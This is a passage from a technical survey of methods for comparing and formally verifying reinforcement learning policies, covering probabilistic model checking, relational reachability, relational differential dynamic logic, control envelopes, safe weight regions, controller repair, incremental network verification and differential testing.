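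For each of the 82 networks in the largest class of identical behaviour, the researchers ranked the ten inputs by how strongly a small change in each would affect the network's output. Only 21 of the 82 networks shared their ranking with another network. The rankings of those 21 differed modestly. A flag for the end of the episode came first in all of them, and the differences were in lower positions, such as whether fuel came second or third.

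The researchers retested five networks with more jobs, and all five had different rankings. They also tested a majority vote among the five and a permissive policy that allows any action at least one of them chooses.

| Jobs | Average of the five | Best of the five | Majority vote | Permissive policy, best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.875 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.423 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
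| 8 | 0.046 | 0.23 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 or 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Gross and colleagues conclude that the vote is better than picking one of the five at random. This is true for six and seven jobs, but with eight jobs the vote always fails, while a random pick succeeds 4.6% of the time.

The last column means that some way of choosing among the allowed actions always succeeds. Finding it takes a model checker and a model of the new task, so the column does not describe a policy that anyone could deploy as it stands. The worst case is 0 for seven or more jobs, because each of the five networks is one way of choosing, and one of them never finishes seven jobs. The permissive policy is more useful for saving memory. It reduced the MDP from 72,064 states to 6,209, and the smaller model still contained an optimal policy.

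The study doesn't show that the different rankings caused the different results. That would require testing a second group of networks with identical rankings to see whether their results stay close as the number of jobs rises. The study leaves the link between rankings and particular changes in the environment to future work.

### Identical with respect to what?

The chains in the taxi study are identical with respect to one property, finishing five jobs. When the tool builds a chain for a property, it skips states that don't affect that property. Two policies can therefore have the same chain even if they act differently in states that both reach. For example, C and D have the same chain with respect to "the vehicle doesn't crash on its first move", because both go to M and nothing after that affects the property. Their chains differ with respect to "the vehicle never crashes".

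This also helps explain the results with more jobs. In the five-job environment, the episode ends after the fifth job, so there is no state in which the taxi is working on a sixth. Neither the training data nor the comparison of chains included such states.

### Policies that choose at random

Many reinforcement learning methods train policies that output a probability for each action. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, build the chain of such a policy by following every action with a probability above 0 and then averaging:

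P(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · P(s, a, s′).

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, and P(s, a, s′) is the probability that this action leads to s′. In their example, a policy chooses "up" with probability 0.3, and "up" leads to state B with probability 0.2. If no other action leads to B, the chain moves to B with probability 0.3 · 0.2 = 0.06.

The original version of COOL-MC followed only the most probable action. Gross and Spieker compared the two methods on policies for three games.

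| Game and event | Top action only | All actions | States, top action only | States, all actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: crossing the road safely | 0.7 | 0.7 | 123 | 496 |
| Avoidance: collision within 100 steps | 0.84 | 0.84 | 625 | 15,625 |
| Crazy Climber: collision at any time | 0 | 1 | 8,192 | 40,960 |

In Crazy Climber, the shortcut of assuming that the policy always takes its most probable action gives the worst possible error. It puts the probability of a collision at 0, but the policy is certain to collide eventually when it samples its actions. Collisions are counted with no time limit, so even a small chance of a bad move in each round can add up to certainty. The full method is slower, taking 22 minutes in Avoidance compared with 1.5 seconds for the shortcut.

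Two separately trained networks almost never output exactly the same probabilities, so requiring their chains to be identical makes little sense. Comparing the probabilities of particular events is more informative.

### Statements about all policies

A designer may want to know whether the choice of policy matters at all, for example whether any two policies crash with nearly the same probability. Checking every pair is impossible if policies can act at random or remember the past, because there are then infinitely many of them.

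*Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking for Relational Reachability* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for such questions. The paper uses "scheduler" to mean a policy that may have memory and may choose actions at random. The algorithm takes a weighted sum of probabilities of reaching given sets of target states. It decides whether there are schedulers for which this sum has a given relation to a number, such as being greater than it or within ε of it. To prove a statement about all schedulers, the algorithm searches for schedulers that violate it.

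The algorithm has four steps:

1. Group the probabilities in the sum that have the same scheduler and the same start state. Each group can then have a scheduler of its own, because a scheduler with memory can act differently depending on where it started.
2. For each group, extend the states of the MDP with a record of which targets the run has already visited. Give a reward on the first visit to each target, equal to that target's weight in the sum. The expected total reward then equals the group's share of the sum.
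3. Calculate the highest and lowest expected reward for each group with standard methods.
4. Add up the highest values and the lowest values, and compare the two totals with the given number.

In the four-policy example, subtracting one scheduler's crash probability from another's, with both starting at S, gives two groups. A crash earns a reward of 1 in the first group and −1 in the second. The expected reward ranges from 0.05 to 0.1 in the first and from −0.1 to −0.05 in the second, so their sum, the difference in crash probability, lies between −0.05 and 0.05. No two policies for this environment, including networks that nobody has trained yet, can differ by more than 0.05 in their risk of a crash from S.

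Schedulers can also reach every value between the two totals. For example, a policy reaches the goal exactly 12 times as often as it crashes if the probability of the goal minus 12 times the probability of a crash is 0. This difference is 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.3 for policy A and 0.95 − 0.6 = 0.35 for policy D. It is also −0.3 for B and C, so none of the four deterministic policies has this property. But a scheduler that follows A with probability 7/13 and D with probability 6/13 has a difference of exactly 0.

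### Why simple policies are harder to search

For equalities, the search is much harder when it covers only policies without memory or randomness, even though there are finitely many of them. Gerlach and colleagues proved that deciding whether some such policy reaches two targets with equal probability is NP-complete. The same problem takes polynomial time with general schedulers, which may use memory and randomness.

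The proof uses the Hamiltonian path problem, the problem of deciding whether some route through a network of points visits each point exactly once. The points become states, and each move between them succeeds with probability 1/2 and otherwise ends the run, so longer routes are less likely to be completed. A second target is reached with a fixed probability, equal to the probability of completing a route that visits every point once. A policy without memory or randomness can't return to a point and later leave the loop, so it can match this probability only by following such a route. A general scheduler can match it without finding a route, for example by stopping at once in some runs and choosing to fail in the others.

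Even for general schedulers, the time can grow exponentially with the number of target sets, because the record in step 2 doubles in size with each one. It stays polynomial in any of the following cases:

- the number of different target sets is limited;
- runs never leave a target once they reach it, as with the goal and the crash;
- every probability in the sum has its own scheduler.

Trained networks usually have no memory, and many always take their top action. A statement that holds for all general schedulers also holds for these networks, but one that fails for general schedulers may still hold for them, because a violation may require memory or randomness. In seven maze problems, Gerlach and colleagues checked whether a robot is always at least as likely to reach its target from one starting point as from another. The answer was no for all seven with general schedulers, but yes for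 four of them when the robot could use neither memory nor randomness. For a difference between two schedulers, as in the crash example, the answer is the same whether or not the schedulers can use memory and randomness.

### Speed and extensions

Earlier tools for such statements accept much more general logics, called probabilistic hyperlogics, but search only policies without memory or randomness. Gerlach and colleagues compared their method with two of these tools, HyperPAYNT and HyperProb, with a one-hour limit per problem. The table contains only problems for which the answer is the same whether or not policies may use memory and randomness.

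| Problem | States | New method | HyperPAYNT | HyperProb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin from 20 biased bits | 383 | under 1 s | under 1 s | over 1 hour |
| Fair coin from 200 biased bits | 39,803 | 3 s | over 1 hour | over 1 hour |
| Robot and janitor, 100 × 100 grid | 994,803 | 6 s | over 1 hour | not supported |
| Robot and janitor, 200 × 200 grid | 7,979,603 | 48 s | over 1 hour | not supported |
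| Timing leak, 8-bit key | 13,039 | under 1 s | 115 s | not supported |
| Timing leak, 12-bit key | 307,175 | 20 s | over 1 hour | not supported |

The robot problem is the closest to a comparison of policies. The robot follows a fixed route, and a janitor who moves around the same grid can block it. The property to check is that any two strategies for the janitor give the robot nearly the same chance of arriving. This is true if the janitor starts in the corner the robot is heading for. It is false if the janitor starts one cell away, because the janitor can then always stop the robot. None of these problems involves a trained network, although a network could replace the robot's fixed route.

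Running time depends on the model's structure as well as its number of states. The coin problem, with 159,603 states, took 218 seconds, far longer than the robot problem with 8 million, because its many loops slow down the calculation of expected rewards. When Gerlach and colleagues reran the coin problem in April 2026, it took 1,761 seconds. They attribute the slowdown to changes in Storm, since their own code for this kind of problem was the same.

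The April 2026 paper also extends the method to events that happen infinitely often, such as a patrol robot returning to its charging station. The test case is a ring of processes that pass tokens to their neighbours, in which each process should have the same probability of receiving a token infinitely often. The tool found that these probabilities are unequal if one process never passes its token on. It handled about 2 million states in 35 minutes, while HyperProb timed out at 512 states.

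The paper also gives an algorithm for several comparisons at once. For example, it can check whether a single policy can be less likely to crash than to run out of fuel and less likely to run out of fuel than to arrive. The algorithm puts all the comparisons into one linear program, because optimising each separately may produce a different policy for each. It still runs in polynomial time when the number of target sets is limited or runs never leave a target. If some comparisons require two values to be at least ε apart, the problem is NP-complete even under these conditions. Gerlach and colleagues had not yet added this algorithm to their tool.

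### When the model is wrong or too coarse

These calculations are exact only for the model. If "wait" really led to a crash with probability 0.12 instead of 0.05, D would be riskier than A, but the proof that D is safer would still be correct for the model. COOL-MC doesn't check that its model matches the environment used for training. In the Freeway experiment, the model was a simplified version of the game with fewer pixels.

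Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, used an MDP estimated from the records of about 17,000 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. He trained a policy that achieves the highest survival probability possible in this model. Analysis showed that the policy relies mostly on which doses the patient has already received and much less on how the patient's condition changes. Gross warns that such a rule may fail outside the training data. Comparing survival probabilities would not have revealed this reliance, since no policy could score higher in the model. *COOL-MC* (2026) applies the same tool to policies for maintaining a network of bridges.

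The sepsis model also groups continuous patient measurements into a finite set of states. Each state stands for a cluster of similar patients, and the policy receives 47 numbers that describe the cluster's centre. The chain reflects a network's output only at these centres, so two networks could have identical chains and still recommend different treatments for a real patient who isn't exactly at a centre.

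Other methods work with continuous states directly. Gross and Spieker describe earlier work by Bacci and Parker, who divide the states into finitely many regions and bound the probability of each action within a region. This gives a range for the probability of failure, so the method can rank two policies only if their ranges don't overlap. According to Gross and Spieker, these methods also scale badly to networks with many layers and neurons.

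Gerlach and colleagues show how to apply their algorithm when the model's probabilities are known only to lie within certain intervals. They turn the uncertainty into extra choices in an MDP, and the number of choices can grow exponentially with the number of next states.

When a probability is known only to lie within a range, an analysis that chooses its value separately for each policy can allow for a difference in risk where none exists. Suppose that "short" and "go" both cross the same icy bridge, and that the chance of a crash there is between 0.08 and 0.12. A and C are then equally risky, whatever the true value is, but the analysis would allow their risks to differ by up to 0.04. To avoid this, it would have to use the same unknown value in both chains.

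## Proving that one policy is at least as safe as another

Equivalence is a sensible goal for a quantized or pruned copy, which should act like the original. It is usually the wrong goal for a retrained policy, which can improve only by acting differently. In the four-policy example, D halves A's risk of a crash by going through M and waiting there. A and D can't be proved equivalent because they act differently at the start state S, but this counterexample doesn't show which policy is safer. Someone replacing A with D needs a one-sided guarantee that D is at least as safe as A, even if it acts differently.

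### Three meanings of "at least as safe"

Such a statement can mean any of the following:

- under the same circumstances, the new policy fails only if the old one fails too;
- the new policy's probability of failure is no higher than the old one's;
- the new policy keeps every safety property, from some agreed list, that the old one has.

Suppose a delivery vehicle can take a north road or a south road. The north road is icy on 10% of mornings and wet on another 20%. The south road is icy on 5% of mornings, but only when the north road is dry. The old policy always takes the north road, drives slowly, and crashes only on ice, so its crash risk is 10%. It never passes the school, which is on the south road. The table shows three possible replacements.

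| New policy | Risk of a crash | No worse on any morning | No more likely to crash | Still never passes the school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the south road | 5% | no | yes | no |
| Takes the south road only when the north road is icy | 0% | yes | yes | no |
| Takes the north road faster and also crashes when it is wet | 30% | no | no | yes |

A policy that is no worse on any morning can't be more likely to crash. None of the other implications among the three senses holds. The old policy can crash, so "never crashes" isn't on the list of properties, and the fast policy therefore keeps every property on the list. If the old policy never crashed and the new one kept that property, the new one would be at least as safe against crashes in all three senses.

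The run-by-run comparison has to pair runs from the same morning. The earlier product of A and D paired runs through a shared random number, so that D crashed only in runs where A did. If any such pairing were allowed, the run-by-run condition would add nothing to the requirement of lower risk, because a policy with lower risk can always be paired with a riskier one this way.

Exact analysis of a finite model compares probabilities, and statistical tests can estimate them without a model. The methods below mostly prove the other two kinds of statement. Treating the new policy as a disturbed version of the old one can also show that the old properties still hold, but only if the two policies' actions stay close.

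### Comparing runs at the same place instead of the same time

*Relational Differential Dynamic Logic* (Kolčák, Dubut and colleagues, 2019) proves statements that compare a run of one vehicle with a run of another, such as "the car that brakes earlier hits the obstacle more slowly." It extends differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that contain differential equations. In this logic, [α]φ means that φ is true after every run of program α. The theorem prover KeYmaera X helps people construct such proofs and checks them.

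In the main example, two cars start at rest at position 0 and drive towards a wall at position 1. The first accelerates at 1 and the second at 2. To prove that the second car hits the wall at a higher speed, we can compare the cars' speeds at the same position. Comparing them at the same time is not enough, because the second car reaches the wall earlier, which leaves the first more time to accelerate.

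| Position | Slow car: time, speed | Fast car: time, speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.50, 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.71, 1.41 |
| 1 (wall) | 1.41, 1.41 | 1.00, 2.00 |

These figures come from solving the equations, which is impossible for many systems. Kolčák and colleagues instead stretch one car's time so that both cars pass every point together. Let v be the slow car's speed and w the fast car's. Multiplying all the fast car's rates of change by v/w gives the following combined system:

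- the slow car's position grows at rate v and its speed at rate 1;
- the fast car's position grows at rate w · (v/w) = v and its speed at rate 2 · (v/w).

The positions now always agree, and the usual rules for a single system apply. One invariant is w² = 2v². The left side grows at rate 2w · 2v/w = 4v and the right side at rate 4v · 1 = 4v, so they stay equal if they start equal. So w is at least v when the cars reach the wall, and we can prove this without calculating when they reach it.

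This applies the idea of aligning two loops in a product program to continuous time. The general rule requires one quantity from each system, here the position. The two quantities must be equal at the start, keep growing throughout and be equal again at the moment of comparison. The position of a car at rest isn't growing, so the version proved in KeYmaera X starts with the cars already moving.

Kolčák and colleagues found the invariant for that version by computer search and write that they have no intuitive explanation for it. One comes from the school formula v² = v₀² + 2ax, where v₀ is the starting speed, a the acceleration and x the distance. Both cars have always covered the same distance, so dividing each car's gain in squared speed by its acceleration gives the same number, 2x.

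Another case study compares two objects that slow down in different fluids, one at a rate equal to its speed v and the other at v². The exact solutions contain exponentials and logarithms, which KeYmaera X can't express. Matching the objects by position leaves only v² ≤ v to prove, which is true for speeds between 0 and 1. So if the object with v² drag starts at least as fast as the other, and neither starts faster than 1, it is never slower than the other at the same position.

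Kolčák and colleagues want such proofs for product lines, in which many variants of one system differ in a single setting. If raising the setting always makes the system less safe, engineers only have to prove that the variant with the highest setting is safe.

None of the case studies includes a learned policy, but the idea can extend a comparison of single decisions to whole runs. Suppose that, at every position and speed, a new policy accelerates no harder than the old one. Then its speed can't rise above the old policy's speed at any position, because it would first have to match that speed, and from there it gains speed no faster. A network verifier could check the assumption by proving that the new output minus the old one is never positive. The argument requires both vehicles to keep moving forward, and both policies to react continuously and change gradually with the state. Policies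 that hold each action for a fixed time would need a more complicated proof because they make their decisions at different positions.

### A shared envelope of permitted actions

It is also possible to avoid comparing the policies with each other. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, compare each network with a control envelope, a rule that permits a set of actions in each state. Their method, VerSAILLE, works as follows:

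1. Someone proves in differential dynamic logic that the system stays safe forever if every action is in the envelope. The proof includes an invariant, which describes the states that the system never leaves.
2. A program called ModelPlex converts the envelope into a formula that is true for permitted actions and false for all others.
3. A network verifier searches the invariant for a state in which the network chooses a forbidden action.
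4. If no such state exists, the network is safe forever.

Steps 1 and 2 don't involve a network, so the same envelope works for every later version of the policy. Step 3 checks only single decisions, but together with the proof from step 1 it covers runs of any length.

One test case is adaptive cruise control, in which a car follows another moving at constant speed. Suppose the follower is closing in at 10 metres per second, can brake at 5 metres per second squared and makes one decision per second. It needs 10²/(2 · 5) = 10 metres to stop closing in. If the gap is 25 metres, the envelope can permit coasting, because a gap of 15 metres will remain after one second. If the gap is 15 metres, it must forbid coasting, because the remaining 5 metres would be too short to brake in. Full braking is permitted at both distances. A new policy can therefore be more comfortable or use less fuel than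 the old one, as long as it brakes in time.

Braking distance depends on the square of the speed, but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore wrote a second algorithm, Mosaic. It encloses each curved condition between straight pieces, passes the resulting linear problems to an existing verifier, and checks any apparent counterexample against the exact condition. This check is manageable because a ReLU network is linear on the small region around a counterexample. Mosaic is sound and complete for piecewise linear networks. For cruise control, it either proved a network safe or listed all its counterexamples in 47 to 300 seconds.

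Teuber and colleagues also tested networks that issue advisories to pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They used an envelope that Jeannin and colleagues had proved safe, and assumed that the other aircraft flies level. They checked eight cases, one for each advisory the pilot might have just received. The tool proved the networks safe in two cases, taking about 20 minutes for each. In each of the other six, it found between 5,259 and 49,428 regions with counterexamples. In one counterexample, the network advises the pilot to climb and then reverses the advisory, which leads to a near collision six seconds later. A list of all such regions could show where a retrained network has to differ from the old one.

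A policy can perform well on average and still leave its envelope. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship in random wind. It performed very well on average, but the verifier found that it was unsafe in large parts of the input space, because certain unlikely gusts could make it fail.

As with any permitted set, the proofs don't show which of two networks is safer if both stay inside the envelope. A network that leaves the envelope may also be safe, because an envelope can forbid harmless actions. Someone has to supply the envelope and its proof for each kind of system. The largest networks that Teuber and colleagues verified had 270 ReLU neurons.

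### Keeping the weights inside a safe region

An envelope check takes place after training, so a failure means training again. SafeAdapt, the method by Anisimov and colleagues, instead restricts training so that every update keeps the old task's safety property. It has three stages:

1. A labelling function marks each action that could lead directly to an unsafe state. States with at least one such action are called critical, and the method lists all of them together with their safe actions.
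2. Starting from a safe policy, the method computes a certified parameter region. This is a box that allows each weight to move up or down by its own amount, such that every policy in the box ranks a safe action first in every critical state.
3. The policy trains on the new task with an ordinary algorithm, PPO. After each update, the method clips any weight that has left the box back to the nearest edge.

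A box of weights, which gives each weight a range of allowed values, can be certified by checking the worst case. Suppose a policy chooses the action with the highest score, and in some critical state it scores a safe action at 2 and an unsafe one at 1, where each score is a single weight. If both weights may move by up to 0.4, the safe score is at least 1.6 and the unsafe score at most 1.4, so the policy always chooses the safe action. If they may move by up to 0.6, the safe score can fall to 1.4 and the unsafe score can rise to 1.6, so the proof fails. With the smaller box, an update that raises the unsafe weight to 1.7 is clipped to 1.4. For a real network, the method computes such intervals layer by layer, which is called interval bound propagation.

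Finding a large box requires a measure of safety that changes smoothly with the weights. Whether the top action is safe can change abruptly, so Anisimov and colleagues use the total probability that softmax gives to the safe actions. If there are M safe actions, a total above M/(M + 1) guarantees that the top action is safe. At least one safe action then has a probability above 1/(M + 1), while all the unsafe actions together have less than 1/(M + 1).

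Below this threshold, the total probability of the safe actions can rise while the most probable action changes from safe to unsafe. Suppose a state has two safe actions with probabilities 0.45 and 0.15, and one unsafe action with probability 0.40. The safe total is 0.60, and the most probable action is safe. If the probabilities change to 0.38, 0.23 and 0.39, the safe total rises to 0.61, but the most probable action is now unsafe. The method therefore requires the safe total to exceed the threshold throughout the box, rather than just rewarding a higher total.

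Anisimov and colleagues call the box a Rashomon set. Its members only have to choose safe actions in the critical states, so they may act very differently from one another, unlike the taxi networks with identical chains.

### SafeAdapt on two grid worlds

In Frozen Lake, an agent must cross a 4 × 4 grid without falling into holes, and the new task moves the holes. In Poisoned Apple, the agent collects apples on a 5 × 5 grid while avoiding poisoned ones, and the new task moves the apples. Anisimov and colleagues compared SafeAdapt with unconstrained PPO and with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the old task. The figures are averages over ten training runs.

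| Environment and method | Critical states handled safely, old task | Safe runs, old task | Reward, old task | Reward, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake: original policy | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Frozen Lake: unconstrained | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake: EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake: SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple: original policy | 100% | 100% | 1.96 | −0.04 |
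| Poisoned Apple: unconstrained | 93% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple: EWC | 93% | 100% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Poisoned Apple: SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

The unconstrained Frozen Lake policies chose safe actions in 88% of the critical states, but 90% of their runs on the old task were unsafe. A policy that chooses unsafe actions in only a few states can still produce many unsafe runs if it passes through those states. In Poisoned Apple, the policies' paths did not pass through such states, so every method produced only safe runs. SafeAdapt's advantage there is that its guarantee also covers runs that start elsewhere.

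An updated policy can keep the old safety property and still perform worse on the old task. SafeAdapt's reward on the old Poisoned Apple task fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as without any constraint. In one of the ten Frozen Lake runs, the updated policy avoided every hole but no longer reached the goal.

On larger versions of Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt stayed safe on the old task in every run. Its average reward on the new task was 1.00 on the 4 × 4 and 6 × 6 grids and 0.88 on the 8 × 8 grid, while unconstrained training and EWC both scored 1.00 on all three. Ten runs with rewards of 0 or 1 can't average 0.88, so that figure probably reflects seven successes in eight runs. On the largest grid, the unconstrained policies chose safe actions in only 49% of the old task's critical states, and the EWC policies did so in 79%.

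### What the box does not guarantee

The guarantee covers only the old task. An updated Frozen Lake policy can't walk into the old holes when it faces the old task, but the proof doesn't rule out its walking into the new ones on the new task. Frozen Lake is also the easier test because its network, unlike the one in Poisoned Apple, receives an input that identifies the task and can therefore learn to act differently in each.

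The labels account only for the next step. This is enough if every critical state has a safe action, as SafeAdapt assumes, because a policy that always picks a safe action then never enters an unsafe state. The assumption can fail in systems with momentum. In the cruise control example, coasting with a gap of 15 metres doesn't cause a collision within the next second, so its one-step label would be "safe". But coasting reduces the gap to 5 metres, where even full braking causes a collision. Anisimov and colleagues suggest taking the labels from a shield, a safety filter that also accounts for later steps.

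The method also has to list every critical state, so it can't handle continuous states unless they are first divided into a finite number of cells. The guarantee covers only agents that always take their top-ranked action.

The box also may not contain a policy that does well on the new task, because it surrounds the old weights and a good new policy may need very different ones. Such a policy is more likely to fall outside the box when the interval bounds are loose, because the certified box is then smaller than the true safe region would allow.

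### Safe updates for models in general

SafeAdapt adapts a more general method from *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025). The method searches for a connected region of weights in which a model keeps a required property, such as at least 90% accuracy on an earlier task. Any training algorithm preserves that property if a final step moves the trained weights to the nearest point in the region. After several tasks, the weights must stay in the intersection of all the regions.

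Unlike Frozen Lake's critical states, a classifier's inputs usually can't all be listed, so the proof covers a sample of them and adds a margin for sampling error. With 1,000 random examples and 99% confidence, the margin is √(ln 100 / 2,000), or about 4.8 percentage points. A certified error rate of 5% on the sample then means at most 9.8% overall. This bound is valid only if the region was chosen without using those examples.

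Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also found that boxes from early in the search gave the best results on the next task, even though later boxes were larger. Later growth mostly widened the ranges for weights with little influence on the output, while the important weights could hardly move. They therefore save several boxes during the search and choose among them when the next task arrives. A small amount of data from the future task can also steer the search towards the weights that will have to change.

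Deeper networks make this problem worse. Interval bounds widen from layer to layer, so a small change in an early layer uses up much of the available margin, and the early layers can end up practically frozen. The experiments tested only image and text classifiers, not reinforcement learning policies, so the only evidence for policies comes from SafeAdapt's grid worlds.

### Patching a controller after a failed proof

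SafeAdapt stops if the old policy is unsafe, because no safe box can surround unsafe weights. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case with ReachECO, a method that uses a failed closed-loop proof to find which decisions to change.

It applies to controllers that divide the state space into finitely many cells and take one fixed action in each. Kresse and colleagues use networks that learn by gradient descent but convert exactly into logic circuits with this structure. The repair goes as follows:

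1. Compute boxes that contain all the states the system can reach, one time step after another, until some box could lead to an unsafe state.
2. Search for other actions that avoid the danger from that box.
3. If there are none, go back one time step and search for actions that stay safe for one step longer. Repeat this as often as necessary.
4. Choose a single action for each cell that satisfies all the requirements found so far, staying close to the original controller.
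5. Resume the proof from the earliest time step that the changes affect.

In the cruise control example, blocking the last action before a collision wouldn't help, because the car is already too close to stop. Step 3 goes back to the earlier decision to coast. Along the way, ReachECO can also record states from which a collision is unavoidable, so it doesn't search them again.

The patched controller acts exactly like the original outside the changed cells, so a run that never enters those cells is the same as before. If the proof succeeds, no run from the given starting states fails within the proved time, so the new controller is also no worse than the original in any of those runs. The method always stops, either with a certified controller or with the answer "unknown".

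For cruise control, Kresse and colleagues repaired five trained controllers and proved that all five stay safe forever when started from about 96% of the states in which a collision is still avoidable. They compared ReachECO with methods that retrain the controller. The table's "losing states" are those from which a collision is unavoidable.

| Method | Told the losing states? | Proved safe | Time | Actions changed |
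|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | yes | yes | 2 s | 8.2% |
| Retraining the same controllers on failures | yes | yes | 25 s | 96.9% |
| Retraining ReLU networks on failures | yes | yes | 1,760 s | 47.8% |
| ReachECO, with full braking as the only repair | no | yes | 19 s | 12.6% |
| Retraining ReLU networks with a safety reward | no | no | 47 s | 41.4% |

The rows with ReLU networks use different starting controllers, so those comparisons are less direct. In this case, the five controllers' mean reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861 after the repairs.

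Another test was a spacecraft docking task, which required verification over more than 850 time steps. One of three controllers needed no changes, and another needed changes in five cells. The third had been safe in only 75.9% of simulated runs, and ReachECO repaired it by changing 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total.

In a third task, a car had to drive around two obstacles. The original controller was safe in all 1,000 simulated runs, but its proof failed at the third time step. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds and completed the proof. The simulated runs almost never visited some of these cells, so the original may have had rare faults there that the simulations missed. Or the over-approximation may have included dangers that don't exist. The certificate is valid either way, but the patched controller is safer than the original only if the faults were real.

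All three systems have few state variables, and the search takes a lot of computation when it has to go back many steps. On a smaller version of the cruise control problem, ReachECO took 163 seconds when it didn't record losing states, 29 seconds when it did and 3 seconds when it was given them all in advance.

### Reusing the old policy's proof

ReachECO keeps the part of its proof before the first affected time step. Other methods try to reuse the proof of an old network for a retrained one.

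Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, reuse a network's safety proof to show that a slightly changed version is also safe. Many such proofs compute a set for each layer that contains all of the layer's possible values, then show that the last set is safe. Cheng and Yan check whether each layer of the changed network still maps the previous layer's old set into its own old set. Each check involves only one layer, so the checks can run in parallel.

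For example, suppose x lies between 0 and 1, the first layer computes h = ReLU(2x), and the output 3h must stay below 8. The old proof used the range 0 to 2.5 for h, which is wider than the exact range of 0 to 2, and concluded that the output is at most 7.5. If retraining changes the weights to 2.2 and 3.1, h is at most 2.2, which the old range still covers because it was wider than necessary. The new output is then at most 3.1 · 2.5 = 7.75, so the property still holds. If a layer does leave its old range, the method widens that range and checks the following layers until one stays within its own old range. In the worst case, it has to verify the whole network again.

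Cheng and Yan tried this on a one-tenth-scale model car that steers by camera. They retrained its network four times in a row and verified the layers after the image-processing part. The new proofs took 38%, 4%, 5% and 9% of the original time, counting only the slowest of the parallel checks. The property is open-loop, so the proofs don't show that the car stays on the track.

A new policy may also visit states that the old proof didn't cover. If the network's output can change by at most 100 times the change in its input, and every new input is within 0.02 of an old one, then every new output is within 2 of an old one. In an example from Cheng and Yan, the old outputs lie between 1 and 8, so the new outputs must lie between −1 and 10, which is within the safe range of −10 to 10.

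Verifiers that split a problem into cases can reuse the list of cases. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) starts the new network's proof from a modified version of the old proof's tree of splits, and chooses further splits based on which ones helped before. The verifier must still check every case for the new weights, but it doesn't have to find the cases again. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) saves combinations of splits that turned out to be impossible. This speeds up a series of related questions about one network, but the saved combinations can't be reused for an updated network, because different weights can make them possible.

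A closed-loop proof can also be reusable if it takes the form of a barrier certificate, a function of the state that is negative at every starting state, positive at every unsafe state, and unable to rise past 0 while the policy is in control. A new policy is safe if its actions also keep the same function from rising past 0. The certificate then works like an envelope derived from the old policy.

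*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) deals with obstacles that appear after deployment. Its method keeps the old certificate and policy wherever nothing has changed and makes repairs around the new obstacles. If repairing the certificate isn't enough, the method also changes the policy, and it retrains locally only as a last resort. On four benchmarks with five new obstacles, the method succeeded every time, usually within tens of seconds, while retraining from scratch failed in most cases. Where retraining did succeed, the repair was 17.3 times faster on average. The repaired policies performed 16.2% worse than the originals.

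## Testing and statistical comparison when proof is out of reach

Many policies are too large for a verifier, and many environments have no model accurate enough for a proof. Testers can usually still run both policies and compare the results. These runs can reveal differences and show roughly how common they are, but they can't rule out differences in untested situations.

### Differential testing

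Differential testing gives two versions of a program the same inputs and compares their outputs, so nobody has to know the correct output in advance. To test two policies this way, a tester starts both in the same state and looks for differences in their actions, paths or rewards.

A divergence between two policies is worth investigating, but it does not by itself show that either policy is faulty. In the four-policy example, A and C choose different actions at S but crash equally often. The tester therefore needs a criterion, such as crashes or total reward, to decide whether a divergence matters.

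The choice of starting states matters because a well-trained policy rarely fails from ordinary ones. Tappler, Cano and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, found difficult states in the video game Super Mario Bros. with a search that involves no trained policy. The search tries actions one after another and backs up whenever Mario dies. When it reaches the end of a level, the places where it backed up mark "boundary states", in which a wrong action can make death unavoidable. The researchers replayed the search's path up to each boundary state, let a trained policy play the next 40 steps and recorded whether Mario died.

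A policy with a large set of moves failed about 38% of these tests, while one that could only run and jump to the right failed 10%. Across all policies and test suites, higher average reward usually went with fewer failures (a correlation of −0.7). But among the policies with little training, the safest one earned the least reward.

If testers can't run the real environment freely, they can first learn a model of it from data. *Learning environment models with continuous stochastic dynamics* (2024) applies this approach to differential testing.

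### Delta: a rival trained on test runs

Differential testing needs a second policy, and training one from scratch can take as long as training the first. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Test*, present Delta, which builds the second policy from the first one's test runs:

1. An existing tool, CureFuzz, spends two hours looking for starting states from which the agent fails. Delta records every run.
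2. A learning algorithm trains a "challenger" on these recordings, without any new runs.
3. Delta spends another two hours making small changes to starting states and running both policies from each. It reports a fault whenever the challenger earns more total reward.

Delta needs only black-box access, meaning access to states, actions and rewards but not the agent's weights. It assumes that the policy and the environment are deterministic, so one run per starting state is enough. Under these assumptions, each reported fault is real in the narrow sense that the challenger's run proves more reward was available. The number of reported faults is a lower bound, since the challenger may miss others.

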